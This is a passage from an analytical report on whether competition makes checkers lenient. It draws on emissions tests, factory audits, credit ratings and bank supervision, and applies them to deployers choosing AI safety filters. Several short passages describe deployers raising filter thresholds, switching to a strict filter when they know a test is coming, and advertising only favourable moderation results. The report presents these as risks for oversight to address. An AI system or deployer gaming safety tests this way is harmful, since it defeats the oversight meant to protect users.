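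The losses among business customers are probably larger, though harder to count. Anthropic presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars when it asked the appeals court to pause the Washington designation. The court refused in April, calling the danger a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

Most customers could legally keep using Claude. Amodei told them in *A statement from Dario Amodei* that the designation applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of Department contracts. Government lawyers took a similarly narrow view of the California designation before Lin struck it down. They said that contractors could use Claude for other work, and even to write software for a military system under a general licence, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War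 Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

Contractors may still leave Anthropic. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that did so would be protecting its business with the Pentagon, even if it had no objection to Claude's restrictions and never came close to triggering them.

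## Vehicle emissions tests and factory pollution audits

No AI provider has published figures on how often deployers choose a looser filter. Economists have much better data on older markets where people choose and pay their own inspector. In New York, where drivers choose which garage tests their car, researchers have examined millions of emissions tests. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers ran an experiment that stopped polluting factories from choosing their own auditors.

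### What a garage gains by passing a car

New York requires emissions tests and licenses private businesses, such as repair shops, car dealers and petrol stations, to do them. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million tests from 11,423 of these businesses between 2007 and 2010. The state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a business can attract drivers with a lenient test but not with a lower price.

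A garage earns little from the test fee compared with the repair work it gets from a loyal customer. Bennett and colleagues cite an estimate of over $2,200 a year for servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, about half of which is gross profit for the garage. Failing a car can also lead to repair work, but the owner can go elsewhere for the retest. The state also grants a one-year exemption to owners who have spent more than $450 on repairs and still can't pass.

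A driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. On average 42% of cars returned, so a failure lowers the chance of return by roughly five percentage points. If each returning car brought $1,100 in profit, one failure would cost the station about $50, more than four times the $11 fee. The true cost is probably lower, because many drivers who come back for the test take their repairs elsewhere.

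Some drivers may also have scrapped their failed cars, which isn't evidence of their preferences. But scrapping wouldn't explain why stations with more rivals nearby were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed.

### How pass rates rise with the number of rivals

The test equipment reads the car's diagnostic computer, so a mechanic has less discretion than in an exhaust test but can still cheat. The mechanic can erase the stored faults just before the test, which turns off the warning light. This also resets the computer's self-checks, and a car with too many unfinished checks fails. But the state allows one or two unfinished checks, so some faulty cars pass before the fault shows up again. A mechanic can also plug the equipment into a healthy car of the same make and model instead.

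Bennett and colleagues couldn't observe this cheating, so they inferred it from pass rates. They counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles; nearly half had none. They compared pass rates for cars of the same make and model, adjusting for age, mileage, test year and broad postal area.

A station's pass rate was on average 0.089 percentage points higher for each additional rival. Since about 7% of cars fail, this is one extra pass for roughly every 80 failures. The increase seems to be about three times as large for the first rival, and the pass rate kept rising until a station had five or six rivals. The table shows how the increase varies.

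| Tests | Change in pass rate per additional rival, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All tests | +0.089 |
| Established stations | +0.073 |
| Stations in their first year | +0.293 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.107 |
| Luxury cars | −0.062 (could be chance) |
| Cars from 1996–2000 | +0.254 |
| Cars from 2001 or later | −0.003 |
| Fleet stations closed to the public | −0.820 |

Luxury car owners are less likely to switch stations, which probably explains why competition doesn't make their tests more lenient. New stations respond most strongly to rivals, and they have good reason to, since about three-quarters close within two years.

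Bennett and colleagues conclude that newcomers lead a race to the bottom, but this seems to hold only in the most crowded places. A new station with no rivals passes almost one percentage point fewer cars than an established one. On the estimates above, the new station becomes more lenient only when it has at least five rivals within two blocks, as about 6% of stations did.

Competition also seems to reduce the number of strict stations more than it adds very lenient ones. Of the stations with no rival nearby, 10.9% were among the strictest tenth in the state, compared with 9.1% of stations with at least one. The difference in the share of very lenient stations was smaller and could be due to chance.

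Over four years, nearby competition accounted for about 39,000 extra passes. Bennett and colleagues suggest that the extra pollution equals that of a million additional cars. Their estimate assumes that each wrongly passed car pollutes about 20 times as much as the average car. That is true of the dirtiest 1% of cars, but probably not of most cars that narrowly fail.

### Whether competition explains the difference

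Pass rates could be higher in busy districts for innocent reasons. Drivers there might look after their cars better, or garages with others nearby might have more time for honest repairs.

The best evidence against honest repairs as the explanation is that competition reduced failures only among older cars. Honest repairs should have helped newer cars too. Erasing the faults works better on older cars, because cars from 2000 or earlier may have two unfinished self-checks and newer cars may have only one. However, older cars fail more often, so there are more failures for any cause to reduce. A comparison limited to cars from 2000 and 2001 would be more convincing.

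Bennett and colleagues also looked at 442 stations that test only their owners' vehicles, such as police cars, and so have no customers to lose. Pass rates at these stations fell by 0.8 points for each nearby station, nine times the size of the main effect. The lack of a rise fits the competition explanation, but that explanation predicts no change rather than a fall. Something else about busy districts probably affects the results, perhaps that city fleets use their vehicles more heavily.

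Garages also choose where to open, and they may prefer places where the cars or drivers differ in ways the records don't capture. Bennett and colleagues accept that they therefore can't prove causation.

Habte and Holm (2022), in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, addressed this problem with 22.5 million Swedish tests from 2010 to 2015. They used instrumental variables, a method that relies only on differences in competition that should be unrelated to the cars themselves, and still found that stations in highly competitive areas were more lenient. Sweden had designed its inspection market to discourage rule-breaking, so careful regulation apparently didn't remove the effect.

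Competition from stations within two blocks probably explains only a small share of fraudulent passes. Bennett and colleagues cite estimates from California, Mexico and New York that inspectors fraudulently pass 20% to 50% of the cars that should fail. Those estimates come from older exhaust tests, which are easier to cheat, but if they held here, these close rivals would account for less than a tenth of the fraudulent passes. A station with no rival on its street can still lose a customer to one a mile away, so the number of close rivals may be a poor measure of how much choice drivers have.

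### What happened when New York tightened its limits

An earlier rule change in New York shows how quickly garages can adapt to a stricter standard. In *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, Pierce and Snyder (2012) studied the older kind of test, in which a mechanic runs the car on rollers and measures its exhaust. On 1 April 2003, the state lowered the limits for two pollutants. For cars from 1983 to 1990, the hydrocarbon limit in the main four-minute test fell from 1.2 to 0.8 grams per mile.

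If mechanics tested honestly, the results should form a smooth curve with no break at the limit. Instead, the number of cars dropped sharply just above the limit, and after the rule change a sharp drop appeared at the new one. The table covers about 213,000 first tests of the 1983–1990 cars, from three months before the change to three months after.

| Result of the car's first test | Before 1 April | After 1 April |
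|---|---|---|
| Clean enough for the new limits | 70.8% | 79.1% |
| Between the old and new limits | 14.5% | 5.9% |
| Too dirty for the old limits | 14.7% | 15.0% |

Cars between the old and new limits should have started to fail in April. About 59% of them disappeared from that group, and the number of clean cars rose by almost the same amount. The pass rate fell from 85% to only 79%, when it should have fallen to 71%.

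Pierce and Snyder think it unlikely that owners repaired their cars early to prepare for the new limits, because the results shifted within the first hours of business on 1 April, and early repairs would have spread the change over weeks. Owners also had little reason to repair a car early, since a retest after a failure and repair was free. The affected cars made up about the same share of tests before and after the change, so owners did not rush to get tested in March, when the old limits still applied.

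More likely, mechanics used a loophole that let them stop a test twice, in case of a mistake or a faulty machine, without reporting it to the state. A mechanic who saw that a car was about to fail could stop the test, make an adjustment, and start again. Some may only have warmed up a cold engine, which would be fair. But many of the extra passes had very low readings, which suggests that mechanics were testing a cleaner car in place of the customer's.

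Pierce and Snyder's results are strong evidence that inspectors can undo much of the effect of a stricter standard. The results don't establish that competition is the reason, because the study didn't compare garages with many rivals to garages with few.

### An experiment with factory auditors

Gujarat's factories had even more control over their inspectors than New York's drivers did. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The factory chooses the auditor and negotiates the fee. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements, since factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that cost around 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant.

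The system had safeguards on paper. An auditor could serve the same factory for only three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the licence of anyone who filed false reports. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a stronger set of measures together with the regulator. They took 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under a new system for two years. It had four parts:

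- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

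Toward the end of the experiment, the same colleges checked factories that had stayed under the old system, so the researchers could measure how false the ordinary reports were. Auditors had reported that boiler dust was within the legal limit at 93% of those factories, but the repeat checks found it over the limit at 59%. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' dust readings were just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with less than a fifth of the repeat readings.

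The next table covers all the main pollutants and follows from Duflo and colleagues' estimates.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to repeat checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system, in which the factory was no longer the auditor's customer, cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one, where they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a factory's reading as within the limit. Better auditors moving to the new system therefore can't account for the drop in false reports.

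### Whether the factories polluted less

About six months after the last audits, pollution readings at factories under the new system were lower by 0.21 standard deviations on average, where one standard deviation is a typical difference between a factory's reading and the mean. The improvement was mainly in water pollution, and the estimated effect on air pollution was close to zero.

This result is less certain than the one for reporting. It depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

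The dirtiest factories seem to have made most of the cuts in pollution, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. It warned of closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit therefore risked little by reporting honestly. The new system also didn't lead more factories to file reports, and roughly three in ten under each system filed none in a given year.

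Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per factory and the costs at $1,300. Both figures depend on strong assumptions, and the cost estimate leaves out some of what factories spent to reduce pollution. Two years is too short to know whether factories would eventually influence the engineers who repeat the readings.

### Which parts of the reform mattered

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat checks, because every factory under the new system got all three from the start. Duflo and colleagues thought the sample was too small to test each part on its own.

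The bonus for accuracy began a year later. Reported pollution at the factories under the new system then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar jump at the others. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but its timing wasn't random, and anything else that changed for those factories at the start of the second year could have contributed.

There is a good argument that random assignment of auditors, adequate fees and checks on readings depend on one another. If a regulator assigns auditors at random but lets factories set the fee, a factory could pay too little for a real measurement. If the regulator raises the fee but never checks the readings, the auditor can keep the extra money and do no more work. Checks alone are also weak if factories still choose their auditors, because an auditor known for leniency will keep getting hired.

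Italy provides evidence on the effect of random assignment alone. Italian mayors chose the auditors who reviewed their town's accounts until 2011, when a reform replaced their choice with a random draw. According to Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*, the draw took effect in each town only when the current auditor's term ended, while the reform's other provisions applied at once. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, could therefore compare towns that had switched with towns that hadn't. Those that had switched ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt, especially where the risk of a captive auditor had been greatest.

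Random assignment may therefore help even without the other Gujarat reforms, at least for town accounts. Vannutelli also found larger improvements where auditors had more expertise. An auditor drawn at random is more independent but may know less about the organisation, so random assignment works best when every auditor in the pool is competent.

India has since adopted part of this approach nationally. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* describes new rules that provide for assigning environmental auditors at random, alongside regulators' existing monitoring. The rules took effect on 29 August 2025, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*.

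### How far the evidence applies to filters

The garage results fit the prediction that exhaust tests would be lenient, since the fumes mostly harm people other than the driver. The driver would be like the deployer in the earlier worked example who bears 1% of the harm and switches the filter off. Many deployers bear a larger share. A toy maker can lose sales to a scandal, as FoloToy did, so it has a reason for caution that a driver lacks.

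Garages also had unusually few ways to compete because the state fixed their prices. Filter companies can win customers with lower prices, faster checks or fewer mistakes, so they are probably under less pressure to be lenient.

In some respects, deployers can loosen a filter more easily than drivers can get a false pass. A driver needs a mechanic who will break the law and risk losing their licence. In 2010, New York revoked 66 stations' licences and suspended 109. A deployer can raise a filter's threshold without anyone's help, and usually without breaking the law.

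The New York evidence is mostly about catering, since it measures how garages treat customers who could leave. It is therefore more informative about filter companies that loosen their defaults to keep customers than about deployers choosing among filters that stay the same. Stations with several close rivals still failed about one car in 15, so free choice made inspections more lenient but not meaningless. Free choice among filters likewise need not lead every deployer to the most permissive one.

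The Gujarat remedy makes more sense for assigning the people who test filters than for assigning the filters themselves. A regulator or provider could collect a fee from all deployers, send each one a randomly chosen tester, and have someone else repeat a fifth of the tests. Assigning filters at random would work badly because a deployer needs one that suits its product. A Tamil homework helper, for example, might be given a filter that blocks most harmless Tamil requests.

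The tests would have to be unannounced, since a deployer who knew when the tester was coming could switch to a strict filter for the day, much as a mechanic tests a cleaner car in place of a dirty one. They would also be harder to score than factory audits, because whether a joke is harmful is more open to disagreement than how much dust a boiler emits. A bonus for matching a second tester's judgment could therefore reward conformity more than accuracy.

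Accurate test results would also need to be backed by penalties. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, and the factories most at risk of that were the ones that cleaned up. A provider can similarly cut off a deployer's access to the model.

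## Credit ratings

Companies that borrow by selling bonds hire and pay the agencies that rate those bonds, much as Gujarat's factories hired their own auditors. But investors who trust a generous rating risk losing their own money, so they have a reason to refuse the bond or demand a higher interest rate. If cautious buyers can protect a market from lenient checkers, they should be able to protect the bond market.

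### Who pays for a rating and who relies on it

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay, on a scale from AAA down to C. Each step is called a notch. Bonds rated BBB− or higher are "investment grade", and the rest are "high yield" or "junk". Three agencies, Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch, have over 90% of the market for rating company bonds, according to *Competition in lending and credit ratings* (Ahmed, 2014).

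Investors used to pay for ratings, but since the 1970s the company or bank issuing the bond has usually paid. Regulators already relied on ratings by then. In 1936 the US barred banks from buying "speculative" securities, which it defined by the ratings of at least two major agencies.

Similar rules now cover much of the market. *Tiebreaker* (Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann, 2009) reports that a US life insurer had to hold over three times as much reserve capital against a BB bond as against a BBB bond. Many pension funds and mutual funds have charters that limit their holdings of junk bonds. More than half of all company bonds belong to institutions with such restrictions. Because these rules depend on ratings, an issuer can gain from a good rating even if investors don't believe it.

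An issuer can also ask several agencies for a rating and publish only the ones it likes. Until the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a bank that disliked a rating could pay a small fee to break the contract and keep the rating hidden, according to *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013).

### How honest agencies can produce inflated ratings

Ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp developed this argument in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009) and summarised it in an article for CEPR, a network of economists.

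Suppose the true quality of a bond is 70 out of 100. Each agency makes an honest estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low, by 2 points if the bond is simple and 10 if it is complex. The issuer sees all the estimates and publishes the highest.

| Average published rating | Simple bond | Complex bond |
|---|---|---|
| One agency | 70 | 70 |
| Best of two agencies | 71 | 75 |
| Best of three agencies | 71.5 | 77.5 |

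With two agencies, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four. The issuer's choice then turns honest errors into an upward bias, which grows with the number of agencies and how much they disagree.

Publishing both ratings also helps the issuer, because a second rating reassures investors. Suppose that reassurance is worth two points to the issuer. Hiding the lower rating gains an average of one point for the simple bond and five for the complex bond, so the issuer should publish both ratings of the simple bond but only the higher rating of the complex one. Skreta and Veldkamp conclude that shopping starts only once assets are complex enough, and that issuers who can shop may then prefer to sell even more complex assets.

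This would explain why ratings went wrong when they did. Issuers had been paying for ratings for decades, and upgrades outnumbered downgrades until shortly before the 2008 financial crisis, by which time complex mortgage securities had become common. These securities defaulted more often than simple company bonds with the same rating. But complexity also makes honest mistakes more likely, and if all the agencies underestimated how many homeowners might default at once, ratings would have been too high even if issuers hadn't shopped around for them.

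The same selection could make a safety filter look better than it is. A deployer who uses OpenAI's omni-moderation could truthfully advertise that it caught 74% of harmful requests in one test and leave out that it caught 1% in another.

### Which agencies rate a company's new bonds

In *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, Kronlund (2020) looked for ratings shopping in data on about 60,000 company bonds. Kronlund first compared agencies' ratings of bonds a firm had already sold to measure how generous each agency had been to that firm, then checked which agencies rated the firm's next bond.

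Kronlund's internet appendix shows that the most generous agency was about 5 percentage points more likely to rate the new bond than the least generous one. For bonds with only one rating, the gap was 12 to 18 points, a large difference given that an even split between three agencies would give each a one-in-three chance. For bonds with two ratings, the gap was 2 or 3 points and could be due to chance. Single-rated bonds made up roughly a sixth of the data in this test, so shopping of this kind probably affects a minority of the market.

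Agencies' generosity is predictable, so an issuer can shop for a generous rating without collecting bad ones and hiding them. About four in five agencies that were generous to a firm in a given year had also been generous the year before.

Issuers also often delayed less favourable ratings until after they had sold the bond, when a low rating could no longer affect the price they got. S&P's ratings were slightly lower, by up to 0.3 notches, when they arrived after the sale.

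Kronlund found that bonds with generous ratings were more likely to be downgraded and to default, so the generosity was at least partly a mistake. If firms favoured the agency that rated them highest only because it understood their business best and the others were too harsh, we would not expect these bonds to do worse. Investors seem to have known that the ratings were too generous, since they demanded higher yields on these bonds.

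In Lerner and Tirole's model, by contrast, sellers of doubtful products choose strict certifiers to persuade buyers. Bond issuers probably do otherwise partly because many of their buyers also have to satisfy a rule.

### The third rating as a tie-breaker

Bongaerts and colleagues studied large US company bonds from 2000 to 2008. Nearly all had ratings from both S&P and Moody's, so the issuer's main choice was whether to add Fitch. The usual rule classified a bond with two ratings by the lower one and a bond with three by the middle one. A Fitch rating therefore mattered most when the S&P and Moody's ratings fell on opposite sides of the investment-grade line.

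| S&P | Moody's | Fitch | Official class of the bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment grade | Junk | No rating | Junk |
| Investment grade | Junk | Investment grade | Investment grade |
| Investment grade | Junk | Junk | Junk |

Adding a Fitch rating could raise the bond's official rating class but never lower it, and did raise it in about a quarter of cases. At the investment-grade line, a favourable Fitch rating lowered the bond's yield, while an unfavourable one had no effect. The two yields differed by about 0.4 percentage points, or $2 million a year on a $500 million bond.

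Away from that line, investors hardly reacted when Fitch added a rating. Fitch's ratings also didn't predict defaults any better than the other agencies' ratings already did. Bongaerts and colleagues conclude that issuers bought the third rating to satisfy regulations, not to inform investors or to shop for a better grade.

Bongaerts and colleagues disagree with Kronlund less than it seems. They studied bonds that already had two ratings, while Kronlund found clear signs of shopping mainly in bonds with one. Their case against shopping also relies on investors ignoring Fitch's optimism, so that issuers gain nothing from it. But issuers did have something to gain at the investment-grade line, where Fitch's ratings were more optimistic than usual. Bongaerts and colleagues accept that this could be shopping or regulatory arbitrage.

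The 0.4 points illustrate a risk in writing rules about checkers. When a rule treats every approved agency's rating as equal, a generous rating is worth money even if nobody believes it.

### Shopping or catering before the financial crisis

Ratings failed worst on collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A bank makes a CDO by pooling loans or bonds and selling claims on the pool in slices. The owners of the top slice get paid first, so most of a typical CDO could have an AAA rating even if the loans in it were risky. A larger AAA slice was worth more to the bank.

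Griffin and colleagues examined 2,790 CDOs from 1997 to 2007, with $1.8 trillion in AAA slices. About 85% of the slices by value had ratings from both S&P and Moody's. This is evidence that banks didn't simply shop among agencies with fixed standards, because many slices should then have had a single rating, from whichever agency was more generous. Of the slices that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, 96% by value got AAA from both.

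If rating standards had been fixed, deals with two AAA ratings should also have been safer than deals with only one. Investors believed they were, and demanded about 0.05 percentage points more interest on deals with a single rating. For a typical deal, having two ratings instead of one was worth around $1.5 million to the bank, about three times the fee for a new rating.

The investors were wrong about single-rated deals. The odds of default for these deals were about a third of the odds for deals with two ratings, after the researchers adjusted for the type of deal, its year and the interest investors had demanded. "Default" here includes failing a financial test in the contract, so it doesn't always mean a missed payment. The gap came mainly from deals sold in 2006 and 2007, at the height of the boom. Only 11% of deals had a single rating, and they may have differed from the rest in ways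 the data don't capture.

The better evidence comes from 716 CDOs for which the researchers had both agencies' assumptions. For the same deal, the agencies' estimates of how likely the underlying loans were to default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how correlated defaults would be differed by 57%. In a common model, these differences were enough to change the size of the AAA slice by about 10%. Yet the agencies typically approved AAA slices of the same size.

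The rating agencies departed from their own models when a competitor was more lenient. When Moody's model supported an AAA slice 10% larger than S&P's did, S&P went about 7% beyond what its own model supported. When Moody's was the stricter agency because of its assumptions about the loans, it moved by about 3.5%. S&P's adjustments predicted later downgrades. There is no obvious honest reason for them, though S&P might have been accounting for good features that its model missed, in which case the deals it adjusted most should have held up well. The agency that originally saw more risk in the loans also later cut its rating further.

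Bankers could apply this pressure because they dealt with both S&P and Moody's. The agencies didn't discuss their ratings with each other, but a banker could tell one what the other was offering. Gary Witt, a former manager at Moody's, told the US commission investigating the crisis that banks would threaten to drop an agency to get their way. Another former Moody's manager, Eric Kolchinsky, said he had managed to refuse only one particularly questionable deal, and the banker then got two AAA ratings by bringing in another agency.

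*The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009), an earlier study, supports shopping instead, because agencies were more likely to downgrade slices with one rating than slices with several. Griffin and colleagues point out that the study covered securities that CDOs had bought, not the CDOs themselves, and that its data ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades. Benmelech and Dlugosz also doubted that shopping explained the collapse, since more than 80% of their slices had two or three ratings. They mainly blamed models that didn't account for many borrowers defaulting together.

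All three explanations may be partly right. Two agencies can both use models that are too optimistic, and the stricter agency can still soften its result to keep a client. The threat of shopping may also have more effect than the data show, because banks have no need to switch agencies if every agency gives in.

### Whether Fitch's growth lowered rating quality

S&P and Moody's dominated the industry for decades, and politicians and regulators often called for more competition. They got some when Fitch grew into a serious third agency.

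Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that the quality of ratings from the two older agencies, S&P and Moody's, fell as Fitch expanded. Their ratings rose, were less closely related to the yields investors demanded, and predicted defaults less well. These findings are consistent with catering, in which S&P and Moody's softened their standards to keep clients who could now turn to Fitch.

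Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the question with the same measure of competition, Fitch's market share. They argued that Fitch's share differs between industries for reasons that also affect ratings. For example, Fitch might have won many clients among electricity companies just as those companies became safer in ways the data don't show. Their ratings would then rise with Fitch's share even if no agency had become more lenient. After accounting for such differences between industries, the three researchers found no link between Fitch's share and inflated ratings.

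Another reason for doubt is that Fitch seldom replaced S&P or Moody's. Ahmed notes that almost every new company bond with a rating is rated by both. An issuer that is going to hire both agencies anyway can't easily threaten either. But healthier industries wouldn't by themselves explain why ratings became worse at predicting defaults, so these objections don't fully refute Becker and Milbourn. The dispute is still open for company bonds. CDOs are different because bankers could and did threaten to take their business elsewhere.

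Other research suggests that competition can improve ratings if the new competitor is paid by investors rather than issuers. Griffin and colleagues cite a study by Xia in which S&P's ratings of companies got better after the arrival of one such agency, Egan-Jones. Egan-Jones had no issuers to please, and its ratings gave investors something to compare S&P's with.

Ahmed studied competition from banks, which investigate borrowers for themselves. A sound company that gets the same rating as a weak one can take out a bank loan instead of selling bonds, and the agency then loses its fee. Ahmed looked at two events that made bank loans relatively more attractive to some companies: the 1989 collapse of Drexel Burnham Lambert, which temporarily shut the junk bond market, and a 1994 law that let banks expand across state lines. After each event, ratings had more influence on the yields of the companies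 most affected, which suggests that the ratings had become more informative.

The outcome seems to depend on which customers can leave. Fitch gave issuers who wanted a higher rating an alternative, while the banks gave one to sound companies that wanted investors to be able to tell them apart from weak ones. A filter company could likewise face pressure both to loosen its filter and to tighten it.

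### What changed after Europe's reforms

The European Union introduced rules on rating agencies' conflicts of interest and rating methods in 2009, and put a single European authority in charge of supervising the agencies in 2011. From mid-2013, issuers of asset-backed securities, which, like CDOs, are claims on a pool of loans, needed at least two published ratings. Agencies also had to send their ratings to a public website where investors can compare them.

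*The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior* (Karimov, Kara and colleagues, 2025) compares the spread, or extra interest over a safe benchmark, on 12,469 slices of these securities from seven European countries before the crisis and after the reforms. If investors suspect that an issuer has hidden a bad rating, they should demand a higher spread on slices with fewer ratings. If they suspect catering, they should demand a higher spread when the agencies agree. The percentages in the table follow from the study's estimates.

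| Difference in spread | 1998–2007 | 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Several ratings compared with one | 19% lower | 3% lower (could be chance) |
| Three ratings compared with two | 22% lower | 26% lower |
| Agencies agree compared with disagree | 19% higher | 1% lower (could be chance) |

Investors stopped charging extra when agencies agreed, which Karimov and colleagues interpret as a sign that catering had faded. The agencies also agreed less often, on about 75% of slices, down from 85% during the boom. But a third rating still lowered the spread, so investors apparently still suspected that issuers with two ratings had hidden a third. Among AAA slices, even a second rating still lowered the spread.

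The reforms should work better against catering than against ratings shopping, because an agency that regularly softens its ratings now has a supervisor, and anyone can compare its ratings with those of its rivals. But the issuer still chooses the agencies, and one that gets a low rating from one of its first two can try another, according to Central Banking's *Credit rating agency failures continue despite EU reforms, paper finds*. Enforcement was also uneven, because national authorities impose the penalties. Some new slices still had only one rating. Requiring issuers to disclose every agency they had approached would be a more direct remedy.

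The crisis itself may have caused much of the change, since agencies and investors would probably have become more careful after such large losses even without a new law. The study has no comparison group of similar securities that were exempt from the reforms, and it measures investors' suspicions more than the agencies' behavior.

The result on catering is also fragile. When Karimov and colleagues compared only closely matched slices, agreement between agencies had no clear effect on spreads in either period, so this comparison showed no change between them. The same method produced the odd result that, after 2013, slices with several ratings had much higher spreads than slices with one.

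US evidence points roughly the same way. In a student thesis, Owlett (2016) repeated the work on CDOs with deals from after the crisis. Many more of these deals had a single rating than before, and deals with two ratings had fewer downgrades than deals with one, the reverse of the earlier pattern. This would be expected if agencies had stopped matching each other's ratings, making a second AAA informative again.

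But S&P and Moody's also disagreed less often about which slices deserved AAA. Owlett thinks banks were informally asking agencies what rating they would give, then hiring only those that would give the rating the banks wanted. A bank that does this never receives an unwelcome rating, so a rule on publishing ratings wouldn't catch it. Frequent agreement could equally be a sign of catering, and Karimov and colleagues treat it as one.

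### When buyers can correct for a generous agency

In the example with two honest agencies, the higher of the two ratings of a complex bond was five points too high on average. An investor who knows the issuer picked the higher one can subtract the five points, and the issuer then gains nothing from its choice. Skreta and Veldkamp accept that shopping distorts prices only when buyers are unaware of it.

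Buyers of company bonds seem to make this correction, at least in part. Kronlund found that they demanded higher yields on bonds with generous ratings. In *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, Badoer, Demiroglu and James (2019) compared ratings that issuers had paid for with ratings that investors had paid for. They also found that investors demanded a higher yield when the issuer-paid rating was more positive.

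Buyers of CDOs were often large institutions too, and they did worse. They noticed when a deal had only one rating, but the prices they paid didn't reflect how far S&P or Moody's had gone beyond its own model. They couldn't easily have known, since a rating doesn't show the agency's adjustment. Buyers can therefore correct for shopping more easily than for catering, because they can see which agencies rated a bond.

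Investors in company bonds can also use years of ratings and defaults to learn how generous each agency is and correct for it. A school buying a homework helper could do the same if it knew which filter the product used, at what setting, and how that filter had done in independent tests.

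## Banks that could choose their supervisor

US banks can change supervisors by changing their charter, the licence under which they operate. A bank that moves to a more lenient supervisor risks losing few customers. The US government insures ordinary deposits, so most depositors have little reason to ask how strict their bank's supervisor is, whereas bond investors can lose money by trusting a lenient rating agency. Supervisors also keep their ratings of banks confidential.

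| Charter | Supervisor | Who charges the bank for supervision |
|---|---|---|
| National bank | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | OCC |
| State bank that belongs to the Federal Reserve System | State banking department and the Federal Reserve (the Fed) | Usually the state |
| Other state bank | State banking department and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | Usually the state |
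| Federal thrift, a savings bank that mainly makes home loans | Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), until its abolition | OTS |

A supervisor funded by fees loses income when a bank leaves. Rosen (2005), in *Switching primary federal regulators*, reports that the OCC lost 2% of its budget when Chase Manhattan took a state charter in 1995. When its successor, JPMorgan Chase, returned to a national charter in 2004, New York's banking department lost 27% of its revenue. In the 1970s Arthur Burns, then chairman of the Fed, warned of a "competition for laxity" among supervisors.

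### Countrywide and the Office of Thrift Supervision

Countrywide, a large Californian mortgage lender, had two federal supervisors, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Reserve. In March 2007 it exchanged its national charter for a thrift charter, as Inside Mortgage Finance's *OTS Approves Countrywide’s Thrift Charter Bid, Alignment of Regulatory, Business Objectives Complete* (2007) reported. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) then supervised both the bank and its parent company.

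Countrywide told National Mortgage News that it was better placed to grow with a single main regulator. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) cites a different explanation from the official commission on the financial crisis, which later said that the OCC had been looking harder at Countrywide's property appraisals and that the Fed disliked its "option ARMs", mortgages that let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt could grow. HousingWire reported at the time that the OTS required less capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses.

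Both explanations could be true, since one supervisor is simpler to deal with than two, and Countrywide was also leaving two critics behind. But if the commission is right, the switch was regulatory arbitrage.

The OTS also supervised Washington Mutual, a $300 billion thrift whose collapse in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in US history. OTS examiners had criticised the thrift's lending for years without forcing it to change. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, includes an internal email from 2005 in which an official found it hard to justify "much more than constantly nagging". The OTS lowered Washington Mutual's rating from 2 to 3, on a scale where 5 is worst, only seven months before the failure.

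The Center for Responsible Lending's *Neglect and Inaction* blames fees, arguing that the OTS and the OCC had come to see banks as customers and feared losing them. This is plausible, but the group was campaigning for a new consumer agency, and the official who wrote the 2005 email gave a different reason, that Washington Mutual had not yet lost much money. Examiners may hesitate to punish a profitable bank even if their budget doesn't depend on the bank's fees.

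The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished the OTS and transferred its powers to other agencies. Banks could still choose between national and state charters. Agarwal and colleagues mention reports that many small banks switched to state charters after the OTS merged into the OCC.

### The same bank under two examiners

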